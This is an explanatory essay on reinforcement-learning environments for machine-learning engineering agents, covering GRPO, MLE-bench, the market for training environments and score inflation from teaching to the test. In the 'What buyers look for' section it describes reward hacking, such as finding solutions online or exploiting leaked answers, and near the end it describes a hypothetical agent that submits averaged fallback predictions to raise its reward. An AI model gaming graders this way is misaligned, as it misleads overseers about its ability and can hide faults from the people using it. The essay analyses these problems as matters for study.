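# Training on benchmark-like environments versus acquiring general machine learning engineering skill

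## What are these training environments, and why do they resemble the tests?

Machine learning engineering is the practical work of making computers learn from data. An engineer prepares a dataset, chooses a model, trains it, works out why it performs badly and tries again. AI developers want language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to do this work on their own. They measure progress with tests that draw heavily on public contests on the website Kaggle and published research papers. They also train the language models on very similar tasks, so a higher score can mean that a model has become a better engineer, that it has practiced one type of test a great deal, or some of both.

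### Learning from graded attempts

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts turn out. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts. An RL environment is a sandbox: a set of actions open to the model, such as running code or searching files, plus the surroundings in which those actions take effect. A task within it consists of a prompt and a grader, the program or second model that scores the result. Training repeats the same few steps many thousands of times:

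1. The prompt gives the model an objective, for instance to predict house prices from a table of past sales.
2. The model makes several separate attempts at it, writing code, running it and reading the output.
3. The grader gives each attempt a score.
4. The training software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever the better attempts did becomes more likely.

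Step 4 needs a rule for deciding how good an attempt was. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If a group of G attempts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

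$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes every piece of text in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. To prevent abrupt changes in the model, training caps how much any one update can gain from changing the probability of a piece of text, and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question.

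Four are enough to show the arithmetic. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, applied GRPO to machine learning engineering at Meta, with a reward that adds up to 1.0. An attempt earns up to 0.1 for setting out its reasoning in the required format, 0.3 for producing a valid file of predictions, and 0.1 for passing a threshold that stands for the median competitor. Passing the bronze, silver and gold thresholds adds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose all four attempts keep to the format:

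| Attempt | Outcome | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code crashes, no valid file | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.23 |
| B | Valid file, below the median | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.31 |
| C | Above the median, no medal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Gold | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.54 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. Attempt C beat the median threshold but is neither reinforced nor discouraged, because it only matched the average of its group. If all four had crashed, the rewards would have been identical and the model would have learned nothing. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 tries. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages on tasks where nearly every attempt fails or nearly every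 attempt succeeds, since the spread there is small.

The formula does not account for why attempt D scored well. The score may have come from a sound diagnosis of the data or from a habit that happens to suit this kind of grader, and the update strengthens either one.

### One task from data to submission

Kaggle hosts contests in which people build predictive models for a sponsor's problem. It ranks entrants on a leaderboard and gives medals to the best. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's test of machine learning engineering, reproduces one such contest in full. The contest's sponsors, researchers at four British universities, wanted to predict the "scalar coupling constant", a measure of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the constant are accurate but take days or weeks per molecule.

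An agent (a language model that acts through tools) starts with a written description and a folder of files. One file lists pairs of atoms with the known coupling constant for each pair. Others give the position of every atom in space. A test file lists pairs from molecules that are not in the training data, without their constants. The agent has to turn positions into useful quantities such as distances, fit a model, check it on data it has kept back, and write a file with an identifier and a prediction in each row. The grader calculates the average error for each type of coupling, takes the logarithm of each average, and averages the results across types. A validation tool checks the file's format but does not give its score. The rules forbid filling in predictions by hand or looking up other people's solutions.

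A Kaggle-style task has a fixed dataset, a stated metric and a hidden test set. Before the agent starts, someone else has decided what to predict and what counts as a good prediction.

### MLE-bench and the medal rate

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, dropped those organised by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They sorted these by how long an experienced engineer would need to reach a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The low-complexity split has 22 competitions (under two hours), the medium split 38 (two to ten hours) and the high split 15 (more than ten hours). Seven more competitions are for development. Running everything requires 3.3 terabytes of data and up to 24 hours per attempt, so many researchers use only the 22 low-complexity competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite.

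Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test sets secret even after a contest closes. In those cases the OpenAI team cut a new test set out of the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and rewrote the grader to match. An agent therefore faces different test rows from the human entrants whose leaderboard it joins. The team checked that sample submissions scored about the same on the old and new sets, which makes the comparison with people reasonable on average and rough for any one contest. Medals follow Kaggle's own thresholds, which depend on the number of teams:

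| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |

The main result is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have earned a medal of any colour. It depends on both the model and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, its memory and a procedure for working. With GPT-4o as the model throughout, Chan and colleagues measured a medal rate of 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. The scaffold alone can therefore produce a tenfold difference in measured machine learning engineering ability. AIDE was designed for Kaggle contests and keeps prompting the model to improve its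 solution until time runs out. The other two scaffolds are general-purpose and often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

The best pairing in the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, reached 16.9%. By February 2026, several entries on the public leaderboard had passed 60%. Researchers still report results on the benchmark. *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, does so and keeps the 24-hour limit. The benchmark has flaws that matter when comparing close scores. Its code repository, *MLE-Bench*, lists several contests whose files reveal answers. One of them, about requests for free pizza, is in the Lite split, and a single leaked column makes perfect prediction trivial.

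### Three other tests

In *PaperBench*, an agent must replicate a paper's results by writing and running code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) divided 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, with help from the papers' authors. The agent never sees these requirements and may not use the authors' code. Its own code must run again on a clean machine, and a language model then judges whether each requirement has been met.

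RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended research engineering problems with automatic scoring. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each problem at eight hours of work for a human expert, and counts an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem.

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is for training as well as testing. It divides more than 200 Kaggle competitions into 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. An agent in place p among N submissions gets a reward of 1 − p/N, which is roughly the share of human entrants it beats.

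### Why training and test look alike

Training environments and tests both need tasks that a machine can set up and score without a person watching. Writing such tasks from scratch is laborious, but Kaggle has hundreds ready-made, each with data, a metric and a record of how well people did. Chan and colleagues chose contests whose metric a local computer can calculate and whose answer fits in a simple table. Someone building a training set would choose on the same grounds. Published papers also come with a goal and reported results, but turning them into tasks takes more time and money. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, and the automated judge cost about $66 per submission in 2025. At that price, grading one GRPO group of 64 attempts at a single paper would have cost over $4,000, which helps to explain why contests are easier to use for training.

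The same environment is often used for both training and testing. Barber and Denain list both uses, and an employee of a company that builds environments (an industry covered below) put demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. MLE-Dojo draws its training and evaluation sets from a single pool of competitions, 68 of which come from MLE-bench. The evaluation set holds only 50 competitions, so some from MLE-bench are almost certainly in the training set. A developer who trained on that set and then reported an MLE-bench score would have trained on part of the test, perhaps without noticing.

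A model has trained on test items if it has already seen the same competition, its winning solutions or its answers. This could easily happen with Kaggle, where the contests and many of their solutions are public. To check, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise where each contest came from. GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, at 8.4% against 8.5%, which is some evidence that it was not reproducing solutions to contests it recognised. The experiment doesn't test whether practice with the format helps, since a disguised contest still has a training file, a metric and a table of predictions to submit.

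A developer can keep every test item out of training and still train on hundreds of tasks with the same layout, the same kind of grader and the same definition of success. This is one way of training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test asks for without using its items. It isn't cheating, and it also happens outside engineering. DeepSeek's GRPO training used about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and scores on those tests rose by about five points each. Scores also rose by four to six points on two Chinese-language tests not covered by the training, though one of them consists of translated GSM8K problems. Such practice can build ability that extends beyond the test, but it is hard to tell how far.

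In the Meta experiment, Zhou and colleagues started from 60 MLE-bench competitions outside the Lite split, the same number as the medium, high and development splits contain together. A chain of language models turned these into 848 synthetic tasks with new subject matter, so a contest about classifying animal photographs might become one about road damage. Each task had only 50 to 200 data samples, which cut the average running time of a piece of code from 196 seconds to 14 and made thousands of attempts practical. The team then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these tasks and tested it on the 22 Lite competitions, none of which had been used to create the tasks. Its medal rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, or from three competitions to five. It is unclear whether those two extra medals mean the model would also do better on a real project, with untidy data and no leaderboard.

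## Who builds and sells environments for machine learning work?

Meta's researchers generated their own training tasks, but AI developers also buy tasks from outside suppliers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 new companies that sell RL environments. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the older companies' main advantage is that they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire people for it. Developers also have teams that build environments in-house, and open platforms collect environments that anyone can use.

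Most of this trade is in environments for ordinary software engineering and office work. The clearest sign of demand for machine learning tasks comes from Google DeepMind, where individual research teams choose what to buy. According to Kourabi and Patel, those teams have looked for coding and computer-use environments, particularly ones related to machine learning.

### Prices and contracts

The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026, except the price of a website copy, which Kourabi and Patel report.

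| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; about $20,000 in rare cases, for complex software engineering |
| A copy of an ordinary website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

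At these rates, a set as large as Meta's 848 generated tasks would cost about $170,000 to $1.7 million. Paper-replication tasks probably cost more than most because their rubrics take a long time to write.

Mechanize, a San Francisco company that sells coding environments, has argued that developers should pay more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compared the price of a task with the cost of the computing needed to train on it. They expected an attempt at a typical task to reach about 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) within a year. They took a price of $15 per million tokens, which xAI then charged for its model Grok 4, and 64 attempts per task:

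$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 64 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 480 \text{ dollars per task per training run}$$

If a developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize argued that spending $100 on a task and then $2,400 on training with it would waste most of the money, so prices should rise to a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The total depends heavily on the length of an attempt, and it falls to $480 with 100,000 tokens, which was Mechanize's estimate for advanced tasks at the time. Mechanize also has an obvious interest in higher prices. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard some months later were still below the forecast.

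Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. More recent figures cover single suppliers. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the nine-person company, which makes environments for financial work, had annualized revenue of tens of millions of dollars by October 2026. Scale AI, an older data company, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

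### Mechanize and replication training

When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, they promised simulations of whole jobs, including long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success". Two months later, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed replication training, a method that depends on very clear criteria. An agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves identically. The grader compares the behaviour of the two programs. This differs from a paper-replication task because the agent copies software instead of reproducing a research result.

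Barnett and colleagues argue by analogy with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Before GPT-3, researchers usually trained a general model and then adjusted it for each task. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, where training on a small number of environments produces skills that break down outside them. They expect training on thousands of varied environments to fix this.

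They have in mind a very large number of tasks. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. A training run with a thousand times as much computing, and the same number of attempts and repeats per problem, would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. People cannot write that many from scratch, but they have already written a great deal of software, and each program's behaviour can be used to check answers.

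Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tests are laborious to write and that engineers seldom need to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that the method would teach management or open-ended planning. The essay contains no experiment, so its claim about general skill is a forecast. The method also fits machine learning engineering less well than other programming, because an engineer trying to improve a model has no finished version to match and often does not know how much improvement is possible.

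In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, describes the test as a response to public benchmarks that misjudge coding ability. An emulator has to reproduce the behaviour of an existing machine, so the test closely resembles the replication tasks that Mechanize recommends for training, and a model trained on many of them would already be well practised at this kind of work.

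### Open hubs and bounties

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, launched a public collection of environments in August 2025. Its *Environments Hub* (2025) presents the collection as an alternative to startups that sell exclusively to a few large developers. Because the hub is public, outsiders can see what people build much more easily than they can with private contracts. Many of the hub's environments are benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* gives two early examples, a set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Prime Intellect's training software accepts environments directly from the hub, so benchmarks published there can also be used for training.

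Prime Intellect pays people to build more environments. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offers $100 to $500 for simple environments and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for complex ones. The work it wants includes popular test suites and paper reproductions. For an established benchmark at the higher tier, the company pays only if several models get the same scores on the new version as on the original. This is a sensible quality check, and it also rewards builders for matching the benchmark as closely as possible. Prime Intellect wrote that it was already training and evaluating its INTELLECT-3 model on community contributions, but it did not list which ones it used for training and which for evaluation.

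The hub's launch notice also included a request for environments based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as efficiently as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps. They could change the optimizer (the rule for updating the small model's weights), its schedule, the starting weights and some other settings. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

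The speedrun has a single automatic score, like a Kaggle-style task, but its grader measures something researchers want, a faster way to train a model. It also takes a lot of compute. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or 1.4 chip-hours per run. Reinforcement learning would multiply the compute needed, because every attempt would include many such runs.

### Why developers make AI research environments themselves

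Barber and Denain report that developers build environments in-house to avoid the supplier's profit margin, keep their training priorities secret, and use their own expertise. They give AI research as an example of such expertise. An AI developer already employs people who train models, but it would have to find accountants to simulate an accountant's job. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing", and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data. Outsiders may therefore know least about the environments most relevant to machine learning skill.

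Developers can also make coding tasks in bulk from past work. Kourabi and Patel describe how the public project SWE-rebench does this with code from GitHub. It started with about 450,000 proposed changes to software projects and selected those that came with tests. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and the change broke nothing that had worked before. This left 21,336 tasks. Developers could run the same procedure on private code, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups partly to get more of it.

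This method works less well for machine learning projects. A bug fix either passes its tests or fails, but a change to a training method may raise accuracy slightly, raise it only on some data, or appear to help by chance.

### What buyers look for

The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A coding agent might find the solution online, or look through a project's later versions for the fix it is supposed to write. Sellers told Barber and Denain that a grader needs many rounds of correction before it withstands reward hacking.

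Buyers also want tasks that the model solves sometimes but not too often. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A good collection includes some tasks that are still too hard, which become useful as the model improves. Buyers also want measurable results. One founder said developers focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected office work to grow quickly for that reason.

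A public benchmark is a convenient template in all these respects. Outsiders have already searched its grader for faults, published scores show how often current models succeed, and any improvement shows up in a score that customers recognise. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people to make training tasks are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". But a task copied from a template can also inherit its faults. For example, one copied from the Kaggle contest with the leaked column would reward a model for searching for leaks.

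Some companies build both benchmarks and training environments. Halluminate published a benchmark in August 2026 with 88 tasks based on company acquisitions, and the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. According to Shao, the company uses such benchmarks to find where models fail, then builds environments around those failures. This is a reasonable way to teach a missing skill, but if a customer later reports a higher score on the same benchmark, part of the increase will come from practice designed around its tasks.

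These incentives make benchmark-like environments likely, but readers can't infer from them how many each developer has bought. The public evidence comes mainly from open hubs, and the largest developers may buy a different mix of environments from the one found there.

### The demand for longer and more realistic tasks

Suppliers also face pressure to move away from short, tidy exercises. A founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to resemble SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a bug and must pass a set of tests. Newer ones also give the agent a programmer's tools, such as a code editor and a task tracker. Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million in July 2026, simulates entire firms, with large codebases, support tickets, email and chat. Its backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises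 $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Another startup, Plato, builds simulated jobs, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

Old tasks also become too easy as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful, which would mean an eightfold to sixteenfold increase in two years.

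Realism can conflict with the other things buyers want. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* introduces a benchmark whose tasks include training a state-of-the-art model to predict protein properties or structures. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of them, so the benchmark was a demanding test but poorly suited to training with GRPO. A seller can award points for partial progress, but must decide in advance which steps count. Graders also miss some aspects of quality. One researcher noted that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are better designed.

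Copies of real software vary in quality too. Another researcher complained that suppliers often use AI to produce "a buggy website which isn't useful". An agent trained on such a site may learn to work around faults that the real product does not have.

### Selling the same tasks to several developers

A seller can offer a task exclusively to one developer or sell it to several. Exclusive use costs four to five times the ordinary rate, so a seller needs about five ordinary customers to earn more than it would from one exclusive customer. Few developers buy on this scale, so exclusivity is attractive for a small company. Kourabi and Patel found that most of the startups they listed sold under exclusive contracts, and that Anthropic was often the first customer.

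Larger suppliers can reach more buyers. Halluminate says its customers include four of the five leading American developers of closed models, though Shao does not say whether they receive the same environments. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American companies. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a report that Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Google completed the hiring deal by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). A non-exclusive licence would leave Mechanize free to supply Google's competitors.

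If several developers train on the same tasks, their models gain practice with the same conventions. Their scores on a similar test would then rise together, and a model from a developer that had not bought the tasks could look less capable than it is. Exclusive contracts only partly solve this problem, because two sellers can each build a version of the same Kaggle contest for different customers.

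Sellers have difficulty tracing how developers use their environments. A developer might use an environment for reinforcement learning or testing, but might also collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. One founder said this is more common among developers that are behind. When asked how customers divided their use between imitation and reinforcement learning, another founder told Barber and Denain that it "would be pretty hard to answer". Kourabi and Patel add that developers reuse website copies for later models and feed records of old attempts into earlier stages of training. A model could therefore learn from a task years after the sale without ever being run in the environment.

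## When does practice become teaching to the test?

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, short of using the test's own items. The paper's examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to a model's early training and choosing training text by how much it raises benchmark scores. The abstract on the conference website limits the term to pretraining, when a model learns from very large amounts of text, but the paper's wording also covers reinforcement learning on Kaggle-style tasks.

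Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such training "acceptable–or, at least, unavoidable". Developers want models that are good at useful tasks, and outsiders can't reliably detect or forbid preparation for a test. The researchers compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained that way had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. But when models have prepared unequally, one may beat another only because it has practised more. In the researchers' experiments on open models, covered below, unequal practice accounted for most of newer models' apparent lead over older ones.

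The Olympic comparison is more useful for judging fairness than for interpreting scores. A race in Mexico City is only meant to identify the fastest runner there, but developers and their customers usually take a medal rate as evidence of something wider, such as how well a model would do an engineer's work.

### Practice as ordinary learning

People learn most skilled work through exercises that someone marks. Statistics students, for example, analyse datasets whose answers the teacher already knows, and this isn't considered cheating when the exam contains similar problems.

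In *Do data competitions improve learning?*, Polak and Cook (2021) randomly assigned 61 postgraduates in Melbourne to one of two Kaggle contests. One was on regression (predicting a number, in this case property prices) and the other was on classification (predicting a category, in this case whether an email was spam). In the final exam, each group did relatively better on questions about the type of problem it had practised. The exam had no leaderboard, so some of what the students learned carried over to a different form of test.

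In the same experiment, students who submitted more often tended to score higher in the contest, but the number of submissions was only weakly related to exam performance. Some of the extra effort may have improved their predictions without improving their understanding. The ranking itself may not matter much for learning. *Can Competition Though Leaderboards Lead to Better Engagement and Learning* (2021) found, in an experiment with 37 students, that competing against fictitious opponents taught them no more than playing alone.

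For AI agents, the argument for practice depends on variety. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), whose authors have links to a seller of environments, attributes the transfer it found to realistic work, many types of task, and grading criteria written by experts. If this is right, a narrow set of exercises is a reason to add more kinds, not to stop using graded tasks. The kind of exercise probably matters too. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities.

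### Practice as teaching to the test

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the opposite case in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wanted to explain why models did well on difficult tests yet made basic mistakes in use, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. He suggested that developers want good scores on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests when they design RL environments. If models also generalize poorly, their scores will improve much faster than their usefulness.

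Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

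The example shows that a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much practice produced it. A high score is good evidence of general ability after a little practice, but much weaker evidence after exhaustive practice. The example doesn't show that 10,000 hours of practice harmed the first student, since the second presumably had more ability to begin with, as Sutskever more or less accepts.

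Patel suggested that developers could either add environments that reward good judgement about code or look for a training method that gets more general skill out of each environment. The first option is meant to fill a gap in the environments, while Sutskever considers poor generalization the more basic problem.

### Teaching items and teaching the curriculum

Educators have argued about this for decades. In *Teaching to the Test?* (ASCD, 2001), the education researcher James Popham distinguished curriculum-teaching, which aims at the knowledge or skill that a test represents, from item-teaching, which aims at the actual questions or at "clone items" that are almost the same. For example, if a test question is about how many pears Gloria has left after eating 3 of her 14, a clone item is about Joe and 14 bananas.

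Popham objects to item-teaching because a test is a sample of the knowledge it is meant to represent. Suppose a vocabulary test uses 25 words from a list of 500. A pupil who knows 300 of the 500 should get about 15 right, or 60%, which matches the pupil's knowledge of the whole list. If a teacher then drills the pupil on the 25 test words, the pupil learns the 10 missing words and scores 100%, but still knows only 310 of the 500, or 62%.

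*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) distinguishes two ways to inflate a score that are less obvious than clones. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on the parts of a subject that the test emphasises and neglect other parts that matter. In coaching, they teach incidental features of the test. For several years, for example, most of New York's test questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation showed four powers of ten and asked for the largest. A pupil could answer by picking the largest raised number, without knowing what an exponent is.

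Researchers detect score inflation by comparing gains on the high-stakes test with gains on an "audit test", which covers similar material but which schools have little reason to prepare for. Kentucky introduced rewards and penalties for schools in the early 1990s and based its tests on the framework of a national assessment. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. Koretz notes that two tests can diverge for other reasons, such as different coverage, but gaps this large between such similar tests make inflation likely.

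Even a change in question format can expose teaching to the test. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Lorrie Shepard, Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) describes a study in which pupils in a large school district took a new test that covered the same content as their usual one but used different kinds of question. They scored seven months of schooling lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on their usual test. The researchers had put both tests on the same scale using pupils in Colorado who knew neither, so a harder test doesn't explain the drop.

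### A ladder of closeness

The Carnegie Foundation's *Teaching to the Test* describes a continuum from planning lessons around a state's objectives to drilling pupils on the actual questions. Machine learning tasks form a similar one. Suppose the test is the MLE-bench contest described earlier, in which an agent predicts the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. From closest to most distant, a developer could train on:

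| Relation to the test | Example of a training task |
|---|---|
| The test task itself | The same contest, with the same molecules and error measure |
| A disguised version | The same data, with renamed columns and a description that no longer mentions the contest |
| A new task generated from the test task's structure | Predicting the force between two machine parts from their positions, with the same file layout and error measure |
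| Another competition of the same kind | Predicting house prices from a table of past sales |
| Engineering work with no leaderboard | Finding out why a laboratory's prediction software has become less accurate since spring |

If a model trains on the same contest it is tested on, a higher score may reflect only memorization. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) points out that close paraphrases also make it hard to tell improved ability from memorization. Paraphrases are harder to remove than exact copies because a filter that looks for matching text can miss them, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

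The machine-parts task contains no answers to the molecular contest, so memorized answers can't explain a gain there. But a model could learn a procedure that works for both, such as calculating every distance and then fitting a separate model for each type of pair. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from business tasks, warns that improvement may be template reuse if the training tasks directly demonstrate the test procedure. The benchmark therefore specifies in advance what knowledge should carry over and what will change at test time.

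House prices and atoms have little in common, but both contests use the usual Kaggle format and require a number in each row. Most of the competitions used in *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) are regression or classification problems, although their metrics vary. The laboratory's problem does not come in this format. The engineer has to work out whether the instrument, the samples or the software has changed, and the right answer may involve no new model.

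A position on the ladder describes how closely two tasks are related, so one training set can occupy different positions relative to different tasks. Meta's synthetic tasks were close relatives of the 60 competitions used to generate them, but only of the same general kind as the 22 Lite competitions used for testing. "Held-out" is therefore an incomplete description of a test task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends holding out whole environments as well as individual tasks, and ideally testing on different types of task.

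The order is also approximate, because the same solution may work well in two contests on unrelated subjects, and a small change to one contest's data may require a completely different approach.

### A working criterion

Popham's distinction and the audit tests suggest that training counts as skill acquisition to the extent that performance also rises on the work people take the score to represent. By this standard, the developer's intentions don't matter, and neither does the resemblance between training and test, though a close resemblance is a reason to check whether other work improves.

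The words "to the extent" are important because the answer is usually a matter of degree. In Kentucky, roughly a quarter of the mathematics gain and none of the reading gain appeared on the national test, even though the same schools taught both subjects under the same pressure.

Applying the criterion requires both a score and a claim about what the score represents. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, recommends stating the intended interpretation before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability. In Meta's result, for example, a small open model went from three medals to five in 22 competitions. If the claim is that the model "wins Kaggle-like contests", this is evidence of skill because the competitions were new to the model and are a fair sample of what the claim covers, though two extra medals are not much evidence.

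A second claim might be that the model "can do a research engineer's job". Suppose the researchers had also given it 20 projects from a working engineering team, and it had completed two before training and two afterwards. The training would fail for this claim, though it would pass for the first, because the contests would have tested only part of the job. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this a question of content validity, meaning whether a test covers the whole of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure.

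Test designers can't settle the matter by defining the ability narrowly. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. Those jurisdictions have had different mathematics standards, but the employer expects the same competence from everyone. Similarly, a company that chooses an AI agent by its medal rate wants working models and has no particular interest in Kaggle's medal rules.

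Some practice fails the criterion but makes a score more accurate. An agent might build good models but score zero because it puts the wrong column names in its submission file. An hour of practice with the format would not make it a better engineer, but it would greatly raise its score and bring it closer to the agent's real skill. Koretz makes a similar exception for coaching when a format is so unusual that pupils can't show what they know. A score can therefore rise because of new skill, inflation or the removal of an obstacle, and only new skill will lead to better work elsewhere.

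### A hard case: debugging and the grader's habits

A single exercise can teach both a real skill and a trick. Suppose an agent trains on contests that give it broken code. It learns to reproduce a failure on a small sample and trace it to a cause, such as labels shifted by one row. It also learns that any valid file scores higher than a crash, so it adds a fallback that submits the average value whenever something goes wrong. Under Meta's reward scheme, the fallback would raise the reward for a failed attempt from 0.1 to 0.4. The fallback is sensible in a contest, but in a company's live system it could hide a fault for months while customers received meaningless predictions.

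Koretz's framework makes it possible to treat the two lessons separately. A test combines many elements of performance. Each element k has a test weight tₖ, which is its influence on the score, and an inference weight wₖ, which is its importance to the claim. If training changes performance on each element by Δpₖ, then approximately:

$$\text{gain in score} = \sum_k t_k\,\Delta p_k \qquad \text{gain in claimed ability} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta p_k$$

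Here are some invented numbers for the debugging agent, where the claim is that it can do an engineer's job:

| Element | Test weight | Inference weight | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the real fault | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 points |
| Suiting the grader | 0.4 | 0 | 40 points |
| Deciding what to measure | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

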